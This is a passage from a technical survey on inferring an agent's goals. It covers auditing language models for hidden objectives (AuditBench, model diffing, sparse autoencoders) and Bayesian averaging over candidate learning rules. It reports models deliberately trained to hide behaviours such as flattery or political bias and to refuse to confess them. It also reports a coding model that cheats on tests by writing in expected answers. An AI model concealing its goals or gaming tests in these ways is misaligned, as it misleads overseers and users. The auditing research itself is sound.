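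All three successful teams found the goal by finding the documents. Marks and colleagues later gave Team 1's sentence to a small search model that compares texts by meaning and has no access to the audited model. It ranked an invented document 20th among millions of texts, high enough for a person to find. The feature may therefore have helped only because it matched text about AI behaviour.

Features did better than this search when the starting point was an ordinary conversation in which the model exploited an error. One feature about reward-model errors was also active at the start of the model's reply in 96 of 100 everyday chats, most of which presumably had nothing to do with reward models. A search for similar text would not find this connection.

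Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours and could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly. The training data could have ruled this out in many cases, because it looked like normal chat and did not demonstrate every behaviour. The data was therefore at least as useful as access to the model's activations for distinguishing an aim from a list of habits. Four teams with different amounts of time and experience are too few to rank the methods.

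### Internal tools against better prompts

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat each audit 16 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. Every version also received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. The investigator could chat with the model and use one other tool before submitting up to ten guesses about the behaviour.

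The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had the audited model continue many different plain-text openings written by a helper model. Without the helper, this method was no better than chat. The table shows the average effect of five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

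| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| From demonstrations | About 34% with or without the tools | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With good prompting tools, the investigator found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, and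 the investigator followed that up.

The investigator sometimes missed a behaviour despite having a useful clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

The benchmark also counts an audit as successful if the investigator names the behaviour, even without identifying its cause. The cheating model might have a narrow habit or a general aim to pass tests. To find out which, someone would need to test it on other kinds of task, as Marks and colleagues did with the held-out errors.

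### Comparing weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and training changes its weights by these amounts:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| Output 2 | +0.40 | +0.03 |

Most of the change comes from one pattern, in which input 1 raises the outputs in the ratio 3 to 4. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives this pattern a strength of 0.5 and the other a strength of 0.05. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest pattern, which here would drop the changes for input 2. On AuditBench, this worked much better than earlier methods for models that had learned from documents, but hardly helped for models that had learned from demonstrations. A second method, which exaggerates the differences between two models' output scores, did equally well without using the weights.

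The AuditBench models may be unusually well suited to this approach. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour through a small add-on that could change a table of weights in at most 64 independent ways, out of thousands possible. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a concentrated change.

Other methods compare the outputs or activations of the two models. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores have changed and can find words related to the training objective even when the relevant examples are mixed with ordinary data. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers had never directly compared weight-based and activation-based methods, and the two groups' published scores measure different things.

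A real difference between two models may have little to do with the purpose of the training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. A method using features and a simpler one using a language model both missed this and reported side effects of the training instead, because the assumption rarely affected answers to the 1,000 test prompts. Some apparent differences come from the measuring tool. In an artificial example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a difference between shared features and features found in only one model appeared with a small dictionary and disappeared when the dictionary was large enough.

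Sivakumar and colleagues had to estimate a learner's parameters from its behaviour, but an observer with the weights from before and after training knows exactly how they changed. The observer still needs the learning rule to infer a reward from that change. In the earlier REINFORCE example, the inferred reward would be 20 instead of 2 if the learning rate were 0.001 instead of 0.01. If the model had learned by imitation, there might have been no reward at all.

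### Learning with fixed weights

A model's developer knows which rule changed the model's weights. But a language model can also learn during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, through what researchers call in-context learning. For example, its choices may improve after someone reports how many points each earlier choice earned. No programmer wrote a rule for this kind of learning, but an observer also needs one to infer the goals of a model acting as an agent.

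In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for such a rule in Llama 3 70B. They told the model to maximise its reward in a game where it went left or right twice and earned points only after the second move. Q-learning predicted its choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated earlier choices.

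Q-learning changes each estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. If a move earns nothing but leads to a position worth 10, and the old estimate was 3, the error with a discount factor γ of 0.9 is 0 + 9 − 3 = 6. For a learner that ignores later rewards (γ = 0), the error is −3. Demircan and colleagues searched Llama's layers for features that correlated with this error and found one with a correlation of 0.58. Llama played worse and behaved less like a Q-learner when they switched that feature off, but switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make its behaviour less like Q-learning.

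This adds evidence about the rule beyond the choices, as would the neural recordings that Portes and colleagues propose for animals. But a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the comparison of choices included only three rules. Demircan and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning model might fit better if it included a tendency to repeat actions.

Their other experiments show that an error signal of this kind doesn't necessarily reveal the model's goals. In one, Llama read a record of a separate Q-learning agent crossing a grid and predicted its next moves. Features in Llama tracked the agent's Q-values and errors, even though the rewards were the agent's, not Llama's. In another, Llama read a random walk through a network of names, with no rewards. A feature still tracked a temporal-difference error about which names would come up later, and switching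 it off reduced the accuracy of Llama's next-name predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%.

Probes have a similar limitation, because the researcher chooses the reward they are trained to predict. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, and identified the 1% of neurons in a layer that mattered most to the prediction. Switching off these "value neurons" in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The value neurons matter for solving problems, but researchers can train a probe to detect signs of a correct answer whether or not correctness is the model's goal. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that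 have unusually large activations.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small network to use a record of exploration to find its way to a reward in new grids and mazes. In the grids, a probe could accurately recover the value of each position from the network's activations, but that value probably did not guide its choices. The probe did even better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward, which suggested that the network was representing space. The network seemed to work out the direction to the reward and move that way. In the mazes, it marked remembered steps on the path to the reward and otherwise headed back towards the entrance. Neither procedure was Q-learning or a standard form of planning, so an observer who had assumed either would have been wrong.

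### Is it gradient descent?

Researchers also disagree about how to describe in-context learning in general. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that transformers, the type of network used in most language models, carry out gradient descent in their activations as they read examples. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that the supporting experiments trained networks on random linear regression problems, which are much simpler than ordinary text. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes both this account and another, in which the network uses Bayes' rule to infer its task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

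Bayesian and gradient accounts of learning can make identical predictions. Suppose a learner estimates an average from a series of values, starting from an estimate of 0. A Bayesian who gives this starting estimate as much weight as one observation will estimate 1/2 after seeing one value of 1 and 2/3 after seeing a second. A gradient learner will make the same estimates if its learning rate is 1/2 for the first value and 1/3 for the second. If both accounts kept making the same predictions about a model's choices, an observer inferring its goals could use either.

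It is hard to know whether an account still holds outside the tasks in which researchers tested it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that small trained networks can closely match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but points out that this does not show that they do so for every prompt. Deciding whether to retry a failed approach, for example, is very different from solving a regression problem.

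### From a name to a goal

A feature is labelled "reward-model errors" because of when it is active, so its effect on the model's answers has to be tested separately. Marks and colleagues did this by strengthening and weakening features. For some errors, strengthening such a feature made the model less likely to exploit them, and the researchers do not know why. In the replication, one feature was active when the model exploited several different errors and also on the invented documents, which suggests a common mechanism. However, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text in the original Llama, and many of the errors involve adding numbers to an answer, so the feature may be responding to that kind of text. The researchers did not report switching it off to see whether the model stopped exploiting the errors.

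Even a feature with the expected effect may represent a belief instead of a goal. Suppose weakening a feature for "passing the tests" makes the coding model stop cheating. The model may have been aiming to pass the tests, or to please a user who it believed cared only about the tests. An observer could tell these apart by having the user say that a failed test is fine, then checking whether the feature still leads to cheating.

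It is also unclear how far results from planted behaviours apply to goals that arise in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues' documents stated the model's objective almost openly, which probably made the related features easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave clearer traces than training in which a tendency develops gradually from many sources. Ordinary training data rarely describes the goal a model will acquire, so the AuditBench models that learned from demonstrations are probably the closer comparison. The internal tools brought no average improvement on those models.

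## Averaging over several candidate learning rules

An observer who cannot find out which learning rule an agent follows does not have to pick one. The observer can list several candidate rules, infer the goal under each of them, and average the results:

P(goal given the data) = sum over rules of P(rule given the data) × P(goal given the data and the rule)

The observer infers the goal under each candidate learning rule as if that rule were known, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its rule given the data. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. The observer computes the weights by applying Bayes' rule to the candidate learning rules, which requires the probability of the data under each rule. Because the goal is unknown too, that probability is itself an average over the candidate goals.

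### Two rules that fit equally well

When the person at the two unmarked buttons gets an apple and then switches buttons, the probability that they want bananas is 0.881 if they tend to repeat what paid off and 0.119 if they tend to tire of it. An observer who thinks the two rules are equally likely stays at 0.5.

More rounds don't help. Suppose the person keeps leaving buttons that gave apples and going back to buttons that gave bananas. Under the first rule, each of these choices multiplies the odds on bananas by 7.39, and under the second it divides them by 7.39. The two probabilities move towards 1 and 0, and their average stays at 0.5.

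A long record doesn't show which rule is right either. If the two fruits were equally likely at the start, any record is equally probable under both rules, so the probabilities of the rules never change.

An observer who gives the repeating rule a prior of 0.9 gets a more definite answer:

| Rounds, all pointing to bananas under the repeating rule | Certain that the person repeats | 0.9 on repeating, 0.1 on tiring | 0.5 on each |
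|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.89996 | 0.5 |

The third column can never pass 0.9, because after a few rounds the only remaining doubt is about the rule, and the presses contain no information about that. The limit would be higher if the observer already had some reason to expect the agent to like bananas. For example, it would be 0.955 with a prior of 0.7 for bananas.

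The final answer therefore depends heavily on the 0.9, which might reflect years of research on how people learn about food or might be an accident of how the observer wrote the list. Suppose the list contains the tiring rule and nine versions of the repeating rule that differ only in λ, the parameter that sets how a learner credits an action for later rewards. Each button press has only one reward, so all nine versions make the same predictions. If the observer gives all ten rules equal weight, repeating gets a total of 0.9, although the observer never decided that it was nine times as likely as tiring.

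### When the true rule is missing

Suppose instead that the person likes apples and tires of them, but the observer's list contains only the repeating rule. The person leaves an apple button with probability 0.881 each time, so the chance of five switches in a row is 0.53. Each switch multiplies the observer's odds on bananas by exp(2), so five switches multiply them by exp(10), or about 22,000. The observer is then almost certain, wrongly, that the person likes bananas. The observer sees nothing odd in the record, because the repeating rule with a taste for bananas predicts the person's choices well.

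Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. For two combinations of a rule and a goal, the log-odds after n rounds are roughly

starting log-odds + n × (average ln probability of the actual choices under the first − the same average under the second)

As n grows, the starting log-odds matter less. If one combination gives the actual choices a higher average probability than all the others, the observer ends up putting nearly all their belief in it. This happens even when every combination is wrong, and the combination that predicts best may not contain the right goal.

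A milder form of tiring makes this easier to see, because its predictions differ from those of the repeating rule. Suppose an apple-lover tires of an apple after getting one, but a banana leaves them indifferent between the buttons. They switch after an apple with probability 0.881 and after a banana with probability 0.5. If each fruit comes first half the time, the candidates give the person's choices these average probabilities (geometric means):

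| Candidate | Average probability of the choices |
|---|---|
| Tires mildly, prefers apples, β = 2 (the truth) | 0.589 |
| Repeats, prefers bananas, β = 0.8 | 0.539 |
| Presses at random | 0.500 |
| Repeats, prefers bananas, β = 2 | 0.474 |
| Repeats, prefers apples, β = 2 | 0.221 |

An observer who considers only the repeating rule with β = 2 will favour bananas by about 2,000 to 1 after ten typical rounds. Adding random pressing to the candidate rules corrects this. If the observer starts out thinking repeating and random pressing are equally likely, then after a hundred typical rounds they will favour random pressing by about 400 to 1. Random presses are not evidence of any taste, so the probability of bananas falls back to about 0.5.

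But if the observer also allows β to vary, the repeating rule with β = 0.8 predicts the choices better than random pressing does, and the observer again becomes confident that the agent prefers bananas. The longer list of candidate rules makes the inference about the goal worse even though it improves the predictions. If the observer adds the true rule, the same hundred rounds favour it over the β = 0.8 version by about 7,700 to 1, and the observer correctly infers a preference for apples.

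The observer could also notice the problem without knowing the true rule. With β = 0.8, the repeating rule predicts that the person will switch 69% of the time after an apple and 31% of the time after a banana, but the actual figures are 88% and 50%. An average score hides this mismatch, so psychologists also check whether a winning model reproduces the kinds of choices people make. The check would not have helped with full tiring, where the wrong model matches every pattern.

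### Learning the planner from data

An observer could train a neural network to represent whatever process turns a person's goals into actions, instead of writing a list of rules. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with planners, which take a map and a reward function and return a policy. Some of their simulated people were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged how often their moves would fail, but none were learning. Each type of person had a consistent and a noisy version.

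Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if a planner can be any function, every reward function fits the data. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They needed a further assumption because, even then, a person who seeks rewards looks the same as one who avoids the opposite rewards. In one method, they trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, which used no known rewards, they first trained the planner to be optimal, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit people's behaviour.

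Each method's score was the share of the greatest possible true reward earned by planning with the rewards it inferred. Across all types of simulated people, the method with known rewards earned 89.5% and the method without them earned 86.4%. Learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, since the same network earned 79.7% with a fixed assumption of Boltzmann choice and 67.0% with a fixed assumption of optimal choice.

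It also had a drawback, because the network could only approximate good planning. When the simulated people were optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1%, about ten percentage points more than the learned ones. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% when otherwise unbiased people chose noisily.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted people's actions after the walls of the grid had moved. These are the results for people who planned optimally:

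| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted best inferred almost useless rewards, while the worst predictor inferred the best rewards. The exact planner's accuracy is low partly because several moves are often equally good and the test counts only the one the person made. That doesn't explain the first row, where a network that learned everything from scratch found a planner and rewards that worked together, even on new maps, but the rewards were not the person's. An observer who weighted the four methods by how well they predicted would have put most weight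 on this network, even though it inferred the wrong goal.

### Tastes, beliefs and temptation together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) comes closer to a true average over behavioural models. It describes a person by their preferences, their beliefs about the world, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptations. The observer starts with a uniform prior over each of these, within fixed limits, and infers them all together from the person's actions.

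The simulated people discount a reward by 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how steeply they discount. Their preferences can therefore reverse as a reward gets closer. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 when eaten and −4 a step later, and a vegetarian meal is worth 2 when eaten and 9 a step later. Without discounting, the meal is better by 11 to 6. When the doughnut shop is six steps away and the café eight, the person values the doughnut at 0.93 and the meal at 1.12, so they set off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, they value the doughnut at 8 and the meal at 2.92, so they now prefer the doughnut.

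A "naive" person does not foresee this and ends up with a doughnut, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, the observer saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and take the long way to the café on a third. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

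The 0.59 would be higher if the observer's prior gave less probability to very noisy choice. Evans and colleagues had no true preference to compare it with, so they asked 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The agreement is encouraging, but such a small majority is weak evidence that either the model or the people were right. In another test, people wrote their own explanations for a single trip. Some thought the person had given in to temptation, and others thought the person didn't know a nearer shop was open. The model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

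The simulated people in this work can learn, for example by walking up to a noodle shop and finding it closed, but they always update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observer averages over the people's possible initial beliefs but not over different ways they might learn.

### Estimating how well the model fits

Another approach keeps one model of the person and estimates how much to trust it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the β of the Boltzmann formula for this. They interpret a low β as a sign that the model is missing something, whereas researchers usually take it to mean that the person is irrational.

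In one example, a small drone has to fly past someone walking across a room. The drone's model assumes that the person will take the shortest path to a known spot, but the person steps around spilled coffee that the drone cannot see. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every step the person takes. When the person leaves the expected path, low values of β become more probable, so the predictions spread out and the drone stays further away from the person.

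A version with two values of β shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose β is either 2, which gives the expected action a probability of 0.881, or 0, which gives it a probability of 0.5. An observer who considers the two values equally likely predicts the expected action with probability 0.690. After two unexpected actions, the observer's probability that β = 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.054, and the predicted probability of the expected action falls to 0.520.

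The fit can also improve again, for instance once the person has passed the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore even out the probabilities slightly between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) mixes in a small share of the initial belief at each step. If that share is 0.1, the probability of 0.054 would rise to 0.099 before the next observation. This would suit a learner, whose behaviour may fit a model of settled choice badly at first and well later.

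Fisac and colleagues assume that the robot already has a suitable reward function for the person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies a similar idea to inferring the reward function itself. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty can still fail, according to the paper, because it assumes that one of its hypotheses is right. The paper proposes a robot that estimates how well its hypotheses can explain what a person does, and learns less from actions that none of them explains. It demonstrates this on a robot arm that people taught by showing it movements and by pushing it.

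This protects an observer against a wrong model that predicts badly. In the button example, it would not help with an apple-lover who fully tires of apples, because the repeating rule explains that person's choices and the estimated β stays at 2. With mild tiring, the estimate drops to 0.8, and the observer still mistakenly comes to favor bananas, but more slowly. Each round adds an average of 0.30 to the log-odds on bananas, compared with 0.76 at β = 2.

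None of these studies averages over learning rules. In 2020, Giles and Chan proposed that future work treat the learning algorithm as a random variable drawn from a family, but did not test the idea. Their grid with 25 candidate reward functions would be a good place to start testing it. The important comparison would be between learners whose rule is on the observer's list and those whose rule is not.

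### Conflicting answers

How an observer combines two learning rules matters when they imply different goals. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that infers goals from her speech and one that infers them from her choices could each assign very high probability to a different goal, and at least one of them must be wrong.

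Multiplying likelihoods, the usual way to combine two independent pieces of evidence, works badly when one of the models behind them is wrong. Suppose that, from a uniform prior, Alice's words give toast a probability of 0.9499, pasta 0.05 and cake 0.0001, while her choices give cake 0.9499, pasta 0.05 and toast 0.0001. Multiplying and rescaling gives pasta a probability of 0.93, although each source alone gave it only 0.05. Averaging gives toast and cake 0.475 each and leaves pasta at 0.05.

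Krasheninnikov and colleagues average behaviour instead of reward functions. Their method simulates an agent that pursues one inferred goal on some attempts and a second inferred goal on the rest, then finds a single reward function that would explain the combined behaviour. Varying the proportions gives a range of reward functions. They prove that following any of these earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two inferred goals. This guarantee is modest, because both inferred goals could earn little true reward.

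The method also has to balance caution against usefulness, because the more errors the robot allows for, the less it can do without asking. In a small cooking task, one source assigns values of 3 to cake and 1 to pasta, and the other assigns 3 to toast and 1 to pasta. Cake and toast both require dough, while pasta requires plain flour. If the robot trusts that at least one source is right about the best dish, it should make dough and then wait. If both values of 3 could be wrong, pasta might be the best dish, and the robot should leave the flour alone.

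### Acting on what remains uncertain

The observer often has to act before the uncertainty is gone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three kinds. "Best-case" methods pick any reward function that fits and act on it. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. "On-average" methods choose the policy with the lowest average loss.

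A flight-booking example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows how these can differ. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, but her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Suppose her assistant gives the first reward function a probability of 0.9. The loss in each case is how far the chosen flight's reward falls short of the best flight's.

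| Flight | Loss if she mainly wants to save time | Loss if she mainly wants to save money | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 64 | 0 | 57.6 | 64 |
| $2, 5 hours | 29 | 5 | 26.6 | 29 |
| $6, 2 hours | 6 | 38 | 9.2 | 38 |
| $9, 1 hour | 0 | 64 | 6.4 | 64 |

A best-case method could choose the first or the last flight, depending on which reward function it happens to pick. The worst-case method chooses the five-hour flight, which limits the loss to 29 but raises the average loss from 6.4 to 26.6. The assistant would make the same choice if the probability were 0.999. Lazzati and Metelli add that worst-case policies are generally hard to compute. These policies also depend on how large the observer allows the rewards to be, because the possible loss is infinite without a limit.

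The on-average method chooses the one-hour flight. Lazzati and Metelli prove that minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward function. For each reward function, the loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one. The best policy's value doesn't depend on the choice, and the chosen policy's average value is its value under the average reward function. Here the average reward is −1.8 per dollar and −8.2 per hour.

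This result makes averaging easy to compute, but it also means that the spread of the observer's belief does not affect a single, final decision. An assistant that was certain of −1.8 and −8.2 would book the same flight. The spread matters only if the assistant can reduce it, for example by asking Alice. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking if it lowers her payoff by less than 6.4.

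Averaging also requires all the reward functions to be on a common scale. Suppose the assistant had written the second one as −90 per dollar and −10 per hour, which describes the same preference. The five-hour flight would then have the lowest average loss, at 31.1, compared with 64 for the one-hour flight. Different learning rules often imply rewards on different scales. In the earlier example of a language model whose answer became more likely during training, one assumed rule implied a reward margin of 0.155 and another implied 8.6. An equal average of the two would be 4.4, almost all of it from the second rule.

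### A central reward function

To average, the observer must also decide how much weight to give each reward function. Equal weight for every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is a natural choice, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. For example, if one road leads to a single shop and another leads to a choice of two, random rewards will favour the second road more often, because the better of two shops tends to be better than a single shop.

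They propose different limits, on the values and advantages that a reward function produces, which give every policy the same weight. The average of the reward functions that fit the behaviour within these limits is their reward centroid, and it has a simple formula. For an agent that always takes the best action, it is 1 for each action the agent takes in the states it visits and 0 for the alternatives. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is

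ln(π(a|s) / probability of the most likely action in s)

The observer can estimate this by counting actions, without a model of the environment. If the assumed behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the agent's true reward function. In a new environment, planning with the centroid mostly leads an assistant to repeat what the agent did. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, each arrow key moved the agent across a grid in the opposite direction from before, but the resulting policies still repeated the original key presses as far as possible. That would be a poor choice if the agent had wanted to reach a particular place.

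Using the centroid also assumes that the behavioural model is correct. The cyclist who has just moved to town takes the hill road on 90% of trips but likes that road least. The centroid is in the middle of the reward functions that would explain these trips if the cyclist were settled, and the newcomer's true reward function is not among them. A system that relied on the centroid would therefore recommend the hill road.

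Kim and colleagues infer a set of reward functions from several imperfect agents, but they choose from it differently, taking the one under which those agents do better than a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. Choosing this way avoids a reward function that gives everything the same value, which always fits but is useless for making decisions. However, it favours goals that make the observed agents look successful, which could mislead someone observing beginners.

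### When hedging helps

Averaging over learning rules is most useful when the true rule is on the list and the rules lead to different choices. In the example of the mildly tiring apple-lover, an observer might give the true rule a prior of only 0.01 and put the other 0.99 on the repeating rule with β = 0.8 and a taste for bananas. After a hundred typical rounds, that observer would still favour apples by about 80 to 1. The list may not need the exact rule, since Chan and colleagues found that the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often good enough. Averaging is also more useful when the observer can ask questions or delay steps that are hard to reverse.

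If the rules predict the same choices, the average only reflects the observer's prior. The observer can test for this by repeating the inference with different starting weights. In the button example, changing the prior for the repeating rule from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the final probability of bananas from 0.9 to 0.6, however many presses are recorded. More presses would not help, and the observer would do better to look for evidence about the rule, such as how the person reacts to an electric shock.

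Changing the weights won't reveal a rule that is missing from the list. To test how much a missing rule matters, the observer can simulate learners that follow rules outside the list and run the whole inference on their choices. If the average stays uncertain about their goals, it offers some protection against unknown rules. If it becomes confident and wrong, as it does after five switches away from apples, the observer should put little trust in a probability close to 1 for a real person's goal. Assuming only that the learner has low regret avoids the need for a list, but the observer would still make the same mistake. Someone who likes apples and keeps leaving them has high regret if the value of an apple is fixed, so the observer would again infer that they prefer bananas.
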